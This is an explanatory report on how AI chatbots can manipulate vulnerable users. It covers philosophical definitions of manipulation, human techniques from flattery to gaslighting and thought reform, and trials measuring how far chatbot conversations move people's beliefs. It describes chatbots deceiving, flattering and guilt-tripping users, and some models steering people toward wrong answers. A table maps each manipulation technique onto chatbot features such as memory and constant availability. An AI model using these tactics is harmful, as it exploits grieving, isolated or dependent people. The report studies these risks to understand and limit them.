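# How AI Persuasion Can Change the Beliefs and Identity of Vulnerable Users

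## What is manipulation, and who counts as a vulnerable user?

AI persuasion is influence that an artificial intelligence system, usually a chatbot, exerts on what a person believes or does. The worry that such influence can be manipulative is older than the technology. Philosophers paid manipulation little sustained attention until the 1980s, when medical ethicists asked whether a manipulated patient can give valid consent. Advertising and online platforms later widened the debate. Chatbots add private conversations that adapt to each user, on a very large scale. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million and describes such systems as a primary channel for practical and personal advice. Some of the people who seek this advice are bereaved, ill, very young or alone.

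An invented example illustrates most of the concepts. Ruth is 70. Her husband Tom died six weeks ago, and his life insurance has paid her $200,000. She asks the chatbot on an investment firm's website what to do with the money. The firm earns a commission if she buys an annuity, a contract that would turn her lump sum into a monthly income and that she could not easily cancel.

### Kinds of influence

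Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the fair kind, which offers relevant facts and reasons that the person is free to weigh. A reply to Ruth would be rational persuasion if it set out the annuity's fees, the cost of early withdrawal, the case for leaving the money in a savings account for six months, and the firm's commission.

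Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, often by hidden means. Suppose the reply to Ruth reads: "Tom spent his life looking after you. Don't undo that by leaving this undecided." This uses guilt to pressure her and tells her nothing about annuities. Deception is deliberately creating a false belief, for instance that a government guarantee covers the annuity when none does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) classifies deception as a special case of manipulation, which allows for manipulation without any falsehood.

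Coercion changes a person's options instead of their reasoning. If the firm also held Tom's insurance money and refused to release it until Ruth signed, she would understand her position and sign anyway. Nudging rearranges the options without removing any, as when the firm lists the annuity first or ticks its box in advance. Whether nudges manipulate is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because more patients then agree to the operation. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to lead with one of them.

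An appeal to emotion may or may not be manipulative. A reply telling Ruth that fresh grief makes large decisions harder, and that she might wait, appeals to her emotions and is good advice. The wording alone doesn't show whether a statement is manipulative either. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Philosophers disagree about what, beyond the words, makes influence manipulative.

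### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition correctly identifies manipulation if Ruth thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser and doesn't know about the commission. It works less well if she recognises the line about Tom as a sales pitch but still feels guilty and buys.

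*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects cases in which people are manipulated by influence they can see. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip. A marketing specialist nearing 30 knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that someone who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and has merely acted on a bad reason. That reply seems strained in the marketing specialist's case, because nobody has taken her options away and the firm set out to give her a bad reason.

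Another objection is practical. If exposure ends manipulation, then whether the firm manipulated Ruth depends on how alert she was. Klenk argues that this shifts the burden onto victims and tempts governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the perpetrators. On this definition, a chatbot with a clear enough disclosure would not be manipulating users, even if it sold just as many annuities.

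Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. People have three psychological "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Ideally, beliefs are true and a person attends to the relevant ones, desires follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible lay-offs at Jill's workplace because she is easier to bully when anxious. The line about Tom works the same way. Ruth's grief is entirely appropriate, but it has no bearing on whether the annuity's charges are worth paying, and the message brings it into that decision. This is manipulation whether or not she notices,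 so the account also covers cases where the manipulation is open.

The 1996 account has three difficulties. The first is that it does not easily cover nagging. If Ruth signs after the twelfth reminder just to make the reminders stop, it is hard to say which of her beliefs or feelings is faulty. Noggle answers in *Manipulation* (2025) that people who yield to such pressure act against their own better judgement, and that this too is a mistake. Others, including the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, doubt this, and Cohen and Noggle debated it in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics. The second difficulty is that someone has to decide which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, and Noggle concedes that no procedure settles this. Reasonable people will differ, for example, over how much a widow's idea of her husband's wishes should count. The third, and the most awkward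 for this report, is that a manipulator must *try* to lead someone astray, and it is not obvious that a chatbot tries to do anything.

Klenk instead defines manipulation in terms of carelessness. On the 2021 definition, a manipulator wants a person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because manipulation can involve careful planning. The firm's software, for example, might try a hundred wordings on customers, keep whichever sells most, and end up with the line about Tom. In that case no employee meant to mislead anyone, and perhaps no employee has read the line. On Klenk's account it is still manipulative, because it was selected to sell, whether or not it showed Ruth anything worth knowing.

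That makes it the account that fits machines best, but it is also broad. An honest table of fees would count as manipulation if the software kept using it only because it sold annuities. So would many things that parents do with small children. Klenk accepts the point about parents and treats the concept as morally neutral, so whether a given case of manipulation is wrong is a separate question. Regulators and experimenters need a narrower concept. Some philosophers, including Cohen, think no strict definition will cover every case, and others suggest asking which specific feature of an influence is objectionable. Experimenters do roughly that when they count manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a message, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency.

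### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the subversion of a person's reasoning, and they hold that every manipulative attempt involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests.

Process harm and bad outcomes can easily occur separately. Ruth may read the line about Tom, feel wretched and close the window, in which case she has suffered process harm but her money is safe. She may buy the annuity out of guilt and find that it suits her. Or she may get scrupulous advice, invest because of it and lose a third of the money in a crash, which is a bad outcome without any manipulation. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish damage to a person's economic interests from damage to autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself,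 which they consider deeper.

Not everyone accepts that the process is harmful in itself. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so manipulation takes away less autonomy than people suppose, and that much of it is benign (courtship is her main example). Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wavers after deciding to leave an abusive partner, and a friend who manipulates her into holding firm. Most people would excuse the friend but still think an honest way of helping would have been better. "Process harm" refers to this remaining fault in the method. The distinction also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

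### Why "vulnerable" does not mean "gullible"

A vulnerable user is one whose age, health, isolation, distress or situation makes harmful influence more likely *or* more damaging. Such a person need not be gullible, or too ready to believe things. Ruth might have spent forty years as an auditor and be harder to fool than most people. She is still vulnerable because she has a large sum of money, faces an almost irreversible decision, and no longer has the person she used to discuss such things with. If the same message changed her views and those of a financially comfortable colleague by the same amount, only Ruth would be risking her security in old age.

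Vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as an intellectual disability or a chronic psychotic illness, or a passing state, such as acute grief, a manic episode, or a week without sleep. It can also come from a person's situation, such as debt, loneliness, or dependence on whoever is giving the advice. Ruth's grief will ease, but until somebody changes the website, the firm will still earn a commission she doesn't know about. Each kind of vulnerability calls for a different remedy, and a screening question about diagnoses would catch only some kinds. Shen and colleagues list the user's vulnerability, an imbalance of power, and the irreversibility of the action as conditions that make an influence worse.

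Different accounts of manipulation suggest that different people are vulnerable. If manipulation is trickery, people who know less about the subject are more exposed, but if it is pressure, desperate people are more exposed, however intelligent they are. Some tactics can also make people easier to manipulate next time. Examples include gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, and "negging", which makes them feel bad about themselves, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions.

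### Beliefs, values and self-concept

Those tactics aim at something other than an opinion about annuities. A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as "annuities are safe". A value is a lasting standard for what is worth wanting or doing, such as "what I leave my children matters more than my own comfort". Self-concept is a person's beliefs about who they are, what they can do and what they are worth, for example "Tom did the money, I'm hopeless at it".

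Strictly speaking, then, self-concept consists of beliefs, but it deserves separate treatment because so many other beliefs and decisions depend on it. A false belief about fees affects one purchase, and Ruth can check it against the contract, but she has no document for checking whether her values are the right ones. And if a chatbot convinces her that she cannot judge financial questions, she will keep bringing it those questions. The belief may even become true, since people who stop making decisions get worse at making them.

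### How a chatbot is built

Several things shape a chatbot's answer to Ruth, and manipulation could enter through more than one of them. In pre-training, developers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including sales scripts and letters of condolence.

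Training on human feedback then adjusts the model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. Typically people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the chatbot to score well on those predictions. People rate answers highly for being pleasing as well as for being accurate. One known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of merit. If Ruth says she will lend the whole sum to a nephew with a business idea, a sycophantic chatbot praises her generosity, even though nobody instructed it to and the firm loses its commission.

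The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, here the investment firm, gives the chatbot before the user's first message. The user usually does not see it. An instruction to favour annuities would go there. Finally, memory stores notes or messages from past chats and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in new chats, which is how a reply could mention Tom by name weeks after Ruth did. Memory allows personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about the recipient. The same note can be used in a considerate answer or a manipulative one.

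### How researchers measure a change of mind

The most common way to measure a change in belief is to ask people how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. Some of the change may have other causes, so researchers also measure a control group. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards instead of chatting. If the chatbot group moves 5 points on average and the control group moves 2, the estimated effect is 3 points.

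Many papers report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 20% of a control group and 30% of a chatbot group change sides. The odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) in the control group and 30 to 70 (about 0.43) in the chatbot group, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The share of people who changed sides is 50% higher in the chatbot group, not 70% higher. The odds ratio also doesn't show how common the outcome is. A rise from 1% to 1.7% gives about the same ratio, but it amounts to 7 extra people in a thousand instead of 100.

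For vulnerable users, the average shift in belief matters less than how the shift is distributed. A mean shift of 5 points could come from everyone moving 5 points, or from one person in ten moving 50 while the rest don't move, which would be far more alarming. The scale also doesn't show whether good reasons or guilt produced the shift. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues separately. Because no ethics board would let them cause participants real harm, their experiments measure small changes in belief and small commitments of money as stand-ins for the losses that someone like Ruth could suffer.

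## Which manipulation techniques are known from research on people?

Guilt is an old sales tactic. The invented message about Ruth's late husband uses it, and so do some companion apps when a user tries to say goodbye. Psychologists were studying tactics like this decades before anyone built a chatbot. Experiments have measured the techniques that get someone to agree to a single request or make a single claim more believable, and most of the effects are modest. The evidence on techniques that change how people see themselves comes mainly from interviews with those who lived through them, because an experiment would mean isolating or degrading volunteers for months.

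### Winning agreement

The psychologist Robert Cialdini spent time among salespeople and fundraisers to learn their methods, and in 1984 he sorted those methods into six principles: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, scarcity and liking. It is usually sensible to act on these principles, for instance by returning favours, keeping one's word and listening to doctors. A manipulator prompts the same behaviour when the usual reason for it is missing, for example by setting a deadline when nothing is running out. Researchers who count manipulative cues in AI messages look for many of the same tactics.

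The foot-in-the-door technique relies on people's habit of sticking to commitments. Agreeing to a small request makes them more likely to agree to a large one later. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned women in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the large request. Few later studies found an effect that large. Meta-analyses in the 1980s found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and many individual experiments found no effect.

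Reciprocity works through a sense of debt, which a gift or a concession can create. The door-in-the-face technique uses a concession by following a large request with a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to mentor young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and nearly everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to help with a trip to the zoo for one afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a successful replication in Germany some 45 years later, in which further analyses supported reciprocity as the cause.

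Social proof is the habit of taking other people's behaviour as evidence. Solomon Asch had people say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, and a Swiss team got nearly the same figure in 2023. When one actor gave the right answer, most of the effect disappeared.

The standard reference on authority is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 men gave a stranger what they took to be the maximum electric shock because a scientist told them to continue. A partial replication in 2009 stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons and found 70% of participants ready to go further. Some of Milgram's participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so his figure may overstate obedience. The evidence on scarcity concerns smaller stakes. People in a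 1975 study found biscuits more desirable when they came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten, but this is weak evidence of how people would respond to a false deadline on a pension.

### Repetition

People also find a claim more believable merely because they have seen or heard it before. In the first experiment on this illusory truth effect, in 1977, participants judged trivia statements on three occasions two weeks apart, and their belief in the repeated statements rose. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, the estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, an average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones, compared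 with 50% if repetition had no effect.

The effect of repetition was 0.47 when people passively took in the statements at the first encounter, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true, although that protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Specific signs that a particular statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, reversed the effect, so that people judged the repeated statement less true than a new one. Repeating the gist in different words also made it more believable, so a chatbot could still benefit from repetition if it made the same point in new wording every evening.

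Intelligence and relevant knowledge offer little protection against the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer. The effect appears from age 5 to 80 and in both clinical and healthy groups. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report it even for implausible claims and ones that contradict what people already know, although Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements over 33 days and found that repetition sways some people substantially more than others, and that these differences resembled a personality trait.

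Nearly all this research uses trivia, headlines or product claims, usually in a single session. A statement about a person, such as "you've never been good with money", may gain credibility in the same way over months, but this is only a reasonable guess. If so, a person's self-concept could shift without anyone arguing for the change.

### Flattery and the sense of being understood

Flattery exploits liking, and it partly works even on people who have reason to discount it. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their suggestions. Players who knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done still rated their own performance and the computer about as highly as players who believed the praise was genuine.

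People can also mistake vague praise for insight. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same description, taken largely from an astrology book, which each student believed was an individual report. It said, for example, that they were self-critical and had unused abilities. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect and have reproduced it many times. People accept a description more readily when it is favourable and when they think it was prepared specially for them.

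A Barnum description fits almost everybody, so by itself it probably does little to change anyone's self-concept. It is more likely to convince people that whoever wrote it understands them. They may then give more weight to the next remark, which could be more specific, such as a claim that they are so perceptive that they have outgrown their friends.

### Intermittent reward

In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked quickly and steadily when food arrived after an unpredictable number of pecks. Once the food stops, animals trained on such schedules also keep trying for longer than animals that were rewarded every time. These results are among the most dependable in psychology. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule.

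It is harder to establish whether human attachment works this way. Donald Dutton and Susan Painter tested the idea in 1993 with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. The severity of the abuse, how much it had alternated with kindness, and the imbalance of power in the relationship together accounted for about 55% of the variation in how attached the women still felt six months later. The study relied on the women's own accounts and could not separate cause from effect. But it describes a recognisable trap, in which people feel that their worth depends on winning back affection that comes and goes. They tend to blame themselves, because their own behaviour is the one thing they can try to change.

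### How people learn who they are

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in full in 1972, helps explain how these techniques could alter a person's self-concept. It holds that people have less inside knowledge of themselves than they suppose, and that when their feelings are weak or unclear, they infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. On this view, a woman who answers a few survey questions concludes that she is helpful, and so agrees to more later.

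A field experiment, *To comply or not comply*, tested that explanation. Thirty people first received a request to answer 8 questions by telephone, which almost anyone would grant, and another 32 received a request to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. If Bem is right, those who refused the first survey should now see themselves as people who don't do surveys. They were less willing than people who had received no earlier request, while those who had accepted were more willing. Refusing had the opposite effect in the door-in-the-face study, where the same person came back with a smaller request and the students had a concession to return. In this experiment the second request came from a different organisation, so it wasn't a concession.

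Groups of about thirty provide only weak evidence, and a far larger test of a related idea had mixed results. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a study across 39 laboratories in which nearly 4,900 students wrote essays, many of them arguing against their own opinions. The students who argued against their own opinions moved towards what they had written. But they moved just as far when they had little choice about writing, whereas Bem's theory predicts a smaller shift in that case, because people learn little about themselves from things they had to do. So putting a view into words, as chatbot users often do, does seem to shift people towards it, for reasons that remain unclear.

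William Swann's self-verification theory, from the 1980s, explains why self-concepts usually resist change. People want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes the world predictable, and Swann found that this holds even when the view is unflattering. In one experiment, participants chose between meeting someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. About three quarters of those with a low opinion of themselves chose the critic. A later meta-analysis supported the general pattern but found that it weakens when people fear rejection, because they then prefer praise.

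Self-verification, the tendency to seek confirmation of one's existing self-view, helps people with a sound view of themselves resist a stranger who tells them they are worthless, but it also keeps an unhappy view in place. Swann and a colleague gave people feedback that contradicted their self-image, then let them talk to a partner or a stranger. The feedback had less effect on people whose partner saw them as they saw themselves. Ruth, who believes she is hopeless with money, might find it comforting when a chatbot agrees with her. Her view of herself would stay the same but become harder to correct.

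### Gaslighting, isolation and coercive control

Gaslighting undermines a person's trust in her own memory and judgement. The word comes from a 1938 play in which the gas lamps dim and a husband insists that his wife is imagining it. People usually check an uncertain memory with someone they trust. In gaslighting, that person gives false answers, so the more the victim checks, the more she doubts herself.

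In 2023, Willis Klein and colleagues published accounts from 65 people who said a romantic partner had gaslit them. Many described a diminished sense of self and a lasting mistrust of others, and those who recovered often credited leaving the partner and spending time with other people. Everyone in the study believed the gaslighting had worked, so we can't use it to estimate how often such attempts fail. Experiments on implanted memories are the nearest laboratory equivalent. Gaslighting damages self-concept in two stages. The victim first comes to see herself as someone whose memory is unreliable, and then needs another person to tell her what happened and, eventually, what she is like.

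Isolation often accompanies gaslighting because other people can counter it. A friend who says "no, I was there, you're remembering it correctly" plays a role similar to that of the lone dissenter in Asch's experiments. Friends and relatives also help a person maintain parts of their identity. A woman who no longer sees her sister or her colleagues has fewer occasions to be a sister or a colleague, and she hears fewer descriptions of herself that differ from her partner's.

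The sociologist Evan Stark put isolation at the centre of his 2007 account of coercive control. He argued that police and researchers who count assaults miss the continuous rules and surveillance that trap women in abusive relationships. A man may dictate how his partner dresses, what she spends and whom she phones, and punish small lapses. In Stark's account, she loses her sense of self because she no longer makes her own decisions. After years of not choosing her own clothes, for example, she may no longer know what she likes. Stark regarded coercive control as a crime against liberty, and England and Wales made it a criminal offence in 2015. A meta-analysis by Susanne Lohmann and colleagues found that it correlates moderately with post-traumatic stress (0.32) and depression (0.27).

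### Thought reform

After 1949 the Chinese Communist government tried to do something similar to whole classes of people. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied this programme of "thought reform" by interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes two overlapping elements of the process. Confession meant exposing and renouncing one's past, and re-education meant remaking the person in the Communist image.

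In the prisons Lifton described, thought reform began with an attack on the prisoner's identity. Interrogators and cellmates told him that he was not a doctor or priest but a spy. Exhaustion and constant accusation made him feel guilty about his real, ordinary failings, and he came to connect that guilt with invented crimes. His captors then rewarded him for confessing with sudden leniency, and in long study sessions he retold his whole life in their vocabulary. Lifton compared the sequence to death and rebirth. Of the techniques in this section, thought reform most openly aims to replace a person's self-concept, and it also supplies the new one.

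How well thought reform worked is uncertain. Lifton sorted his Western subjects into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters. Edgar Schein's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) covered only fifteen former prisoners, whom his team chose because they had experienced the full force of the process. Neither sample can provide a success rate. Subjects in both studies were imprisoned while being persuaded, so the studies cannot show what persuasion would have achieved without imprisonment. Lifton rejected the popular idea of an irresistible method for gaining total control of a mind.

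The book ends with features he thought any such environment would share, including control over what people hear, compulsory confession, jargon that cuts thinking short, and doctrine that overrides personal experience. By the 1980s he was hearing that people who removed recruits from cults were using this chapter, and that cult leaders were also studying it, ostensibly to show that their groups were different.

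### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The American journalist Edward Hunter coined "brainwashing" from a Chinese colloquialism, and the word soon came to cover religious conversion. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in Guyana, most by drinking cyanide, and many people could find no explanation other than brainwashing. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to accept that cults controlled minds, while sociologists tended to reject the idea. The disagreement had practical consequences because some parents were paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith.

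The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies and widely believed to be brainwashed. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls tracking over 1,000 people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London during 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, put the share who were full-time members two years later at 4%. Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She also thought critics had overlooked what the movement offered. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, argues that it gave young people something they felt, or could easily be led to feel, was missing from their lives.

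The other side can fairly reply that four in a hundred is a great many if the outcome is a full-time commitment to a new religion. The evangelist Billy Graham reportedly persuaded only about one in a hundred of his audiences to come forward, and those people then went home to their jobs. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki goes further and says that recruitment is irrelevant because brainwashing acts on people who have already converted. Zablocki (2005) describes it as an ordinary though very powerful form of social influence that binds them to the group's view of the world without taking away their free will. His earlier paper, *Exit Cost Analysis*, treats brainwashing as one of several things that make it hard to leave.

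Barker's finding that most people who joined left within two years bears on that theory, but her 90% figure does not. The church may still have had a strong hold on a small minority, and her figures cannot rule that out. Former members' testimony does not settle the question either, because, as Barker points out, people who have been deprogrammed condemn their old movements much more harshly than people who simply left.

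Many accounts treat the judgment of the American Psychological Association (APA) as final. A task force under the psychologist Margaret Singer had submitted a draft report on "deceptive and indirect" persuasion by cults and some forms of therapy. In the APA's *Memorandum* (1987), the responsible board rejected the draft because it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, complained that the report drew strong conclusions even though the field had no good, hard data.

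The APA rejected a poor report, but the board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* objects, with some justification, to scholars who have cited the memorandum as the profession's final verdict.

Researchers disagreed about brainwashing partly because of the word itself. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) finds that sociologists never agreed on whether it named a psychological condition or a social programme, and someone can easily believe that the programme exists but doubt the condition. The two sides disagree less than the argument over the word suggests. Hardly any of these researchers claim that a technique works on everybody, and the evidence fits one that fails with most people but works on a few.

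In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, Galanter (1980) gave psychological tests to 104 people at the church's workshops in the United States. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners believed the church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This is weak evidence because only about nine people joined, but it agrees with the accounts of gaslighting and coercive control, where outside relationships also made the difference.

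### From people to chatbots

Thought reform and coercive control both relied on powers that a chatbot lacks, such as locking a cell, withholding wages or threatening a beating. But a chatbot can talk with millions of people at once, at any hour, and search months of conversation for an exact phrase, which no human confidant can do. The table matches the techniques to the chatbot features that could be used to apply them. The matches are inferences from how each technique works on people, and an asterisk marks a feature with no human counterpart.

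| Technique | Chatbot feature | How the feature could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Memory* | Earlier small agreements become grounds for larger ones |
| Reciprocity | Constant availability* | Hours of free help leave a sense of debt |
| Social proof, authority | Apparent authority | Fluent claims about what experts advise or "most people" do |
| Scarcity | Privacy | Nobody else is present to question a false deadline |
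| Repetition | Constant availability* | The same point returns daily in new words |
| Flattery, Barnum effect | Agreement, memory* | Praise includes personal details and feels like insight |
| Intermittent reward | Constant availability* | The user can try again for a warm reply at any hour |
| Self-perception | Memory* | Replies quote the user's past words as proof of who they are |
| Self-verification | Agreement | Replies confirm a low opinion the user already holds |
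| Gaslighting | Apparent authority, memory* | The user trusts the chatbot's account over their own recollection |
| Isolation, coercive control | Privacy, constant availability* | The chatbot takes the place of people who would disagree |
| Thought reform | Privacy, memory* | Confessions accumulate, and replies retell the user's life in new terms |

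## How far can a conversation with an AI move the beliefs of ordinary adults?

In randomised trials, a chat of about ten minutes with an AI that is trying to persuade typically moves people's beliefs by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the effect seems to come from the information the AI gives, whether or not it is true, and less from the psychological techniques that people use on each other. Participants were mostly paid volunteers from the general public, so these results are the baseline for judging any extra effect on vulnerable people.

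### Conspiracy beliefs

The first of these trials to attract wide attention was Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

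In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 people and still show a 20% drop in belief that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

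Costello, Pennycook and Rand have also repeated their original study with a newer model. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the one that used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while the control group's fell by 1.4 points, an effect of about 13 points. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% finished on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

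In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe their own analysis of transcripts from the 2024 trial, which found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible for trusting official sources. One wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." The researchers worry that such people left more convinced than they arrived, although angry replies can't establish that. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, people who called the theory very important to their worldview still moved about 10 points relative to the control group, compared with about 15 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Strong believers therefore do move on average, but a few may still become more convinced.

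### Political opinions

Political opinions are different because often neither side is simply wrong. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political statement with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

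*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments involving real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with models available in 2024 and 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each voter to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were closer to 10 points. Even the 4-point shift is larger than researchers usually find for a television advertisement. The American figure may be lower because voters there had already heard a lot about both candidates. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which a voter outside an experiment might not know.

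### AI against human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. When the assigned answer was wrong, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those who talked to Claude got 55% right when it argued for a wrong answer and 82% when it argued for the right one. DeepSeek v3 did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall, but it was better at misleading people.

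Amateurs are fairly easy to out-persuade, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The AI side used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points and ordinary people by 8.2. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p.

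The result doesn't hold for every model and setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found that AI was sometimes more persuasive than humans and sometimes less, with context explaining much of the difference. All of the 2026 contests took place in typed text between strangers, which suits an AI, and a friend talking in person might do better.

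### What does the persuading

The AI beat the debaters mostly because it wrote faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the best debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims correlated closely with how far people's beliefs moved.

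The 2025 trial in the UK also supports this. Its researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the one that told the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two methods from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the plain instruction. Model size mattered only moderately. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

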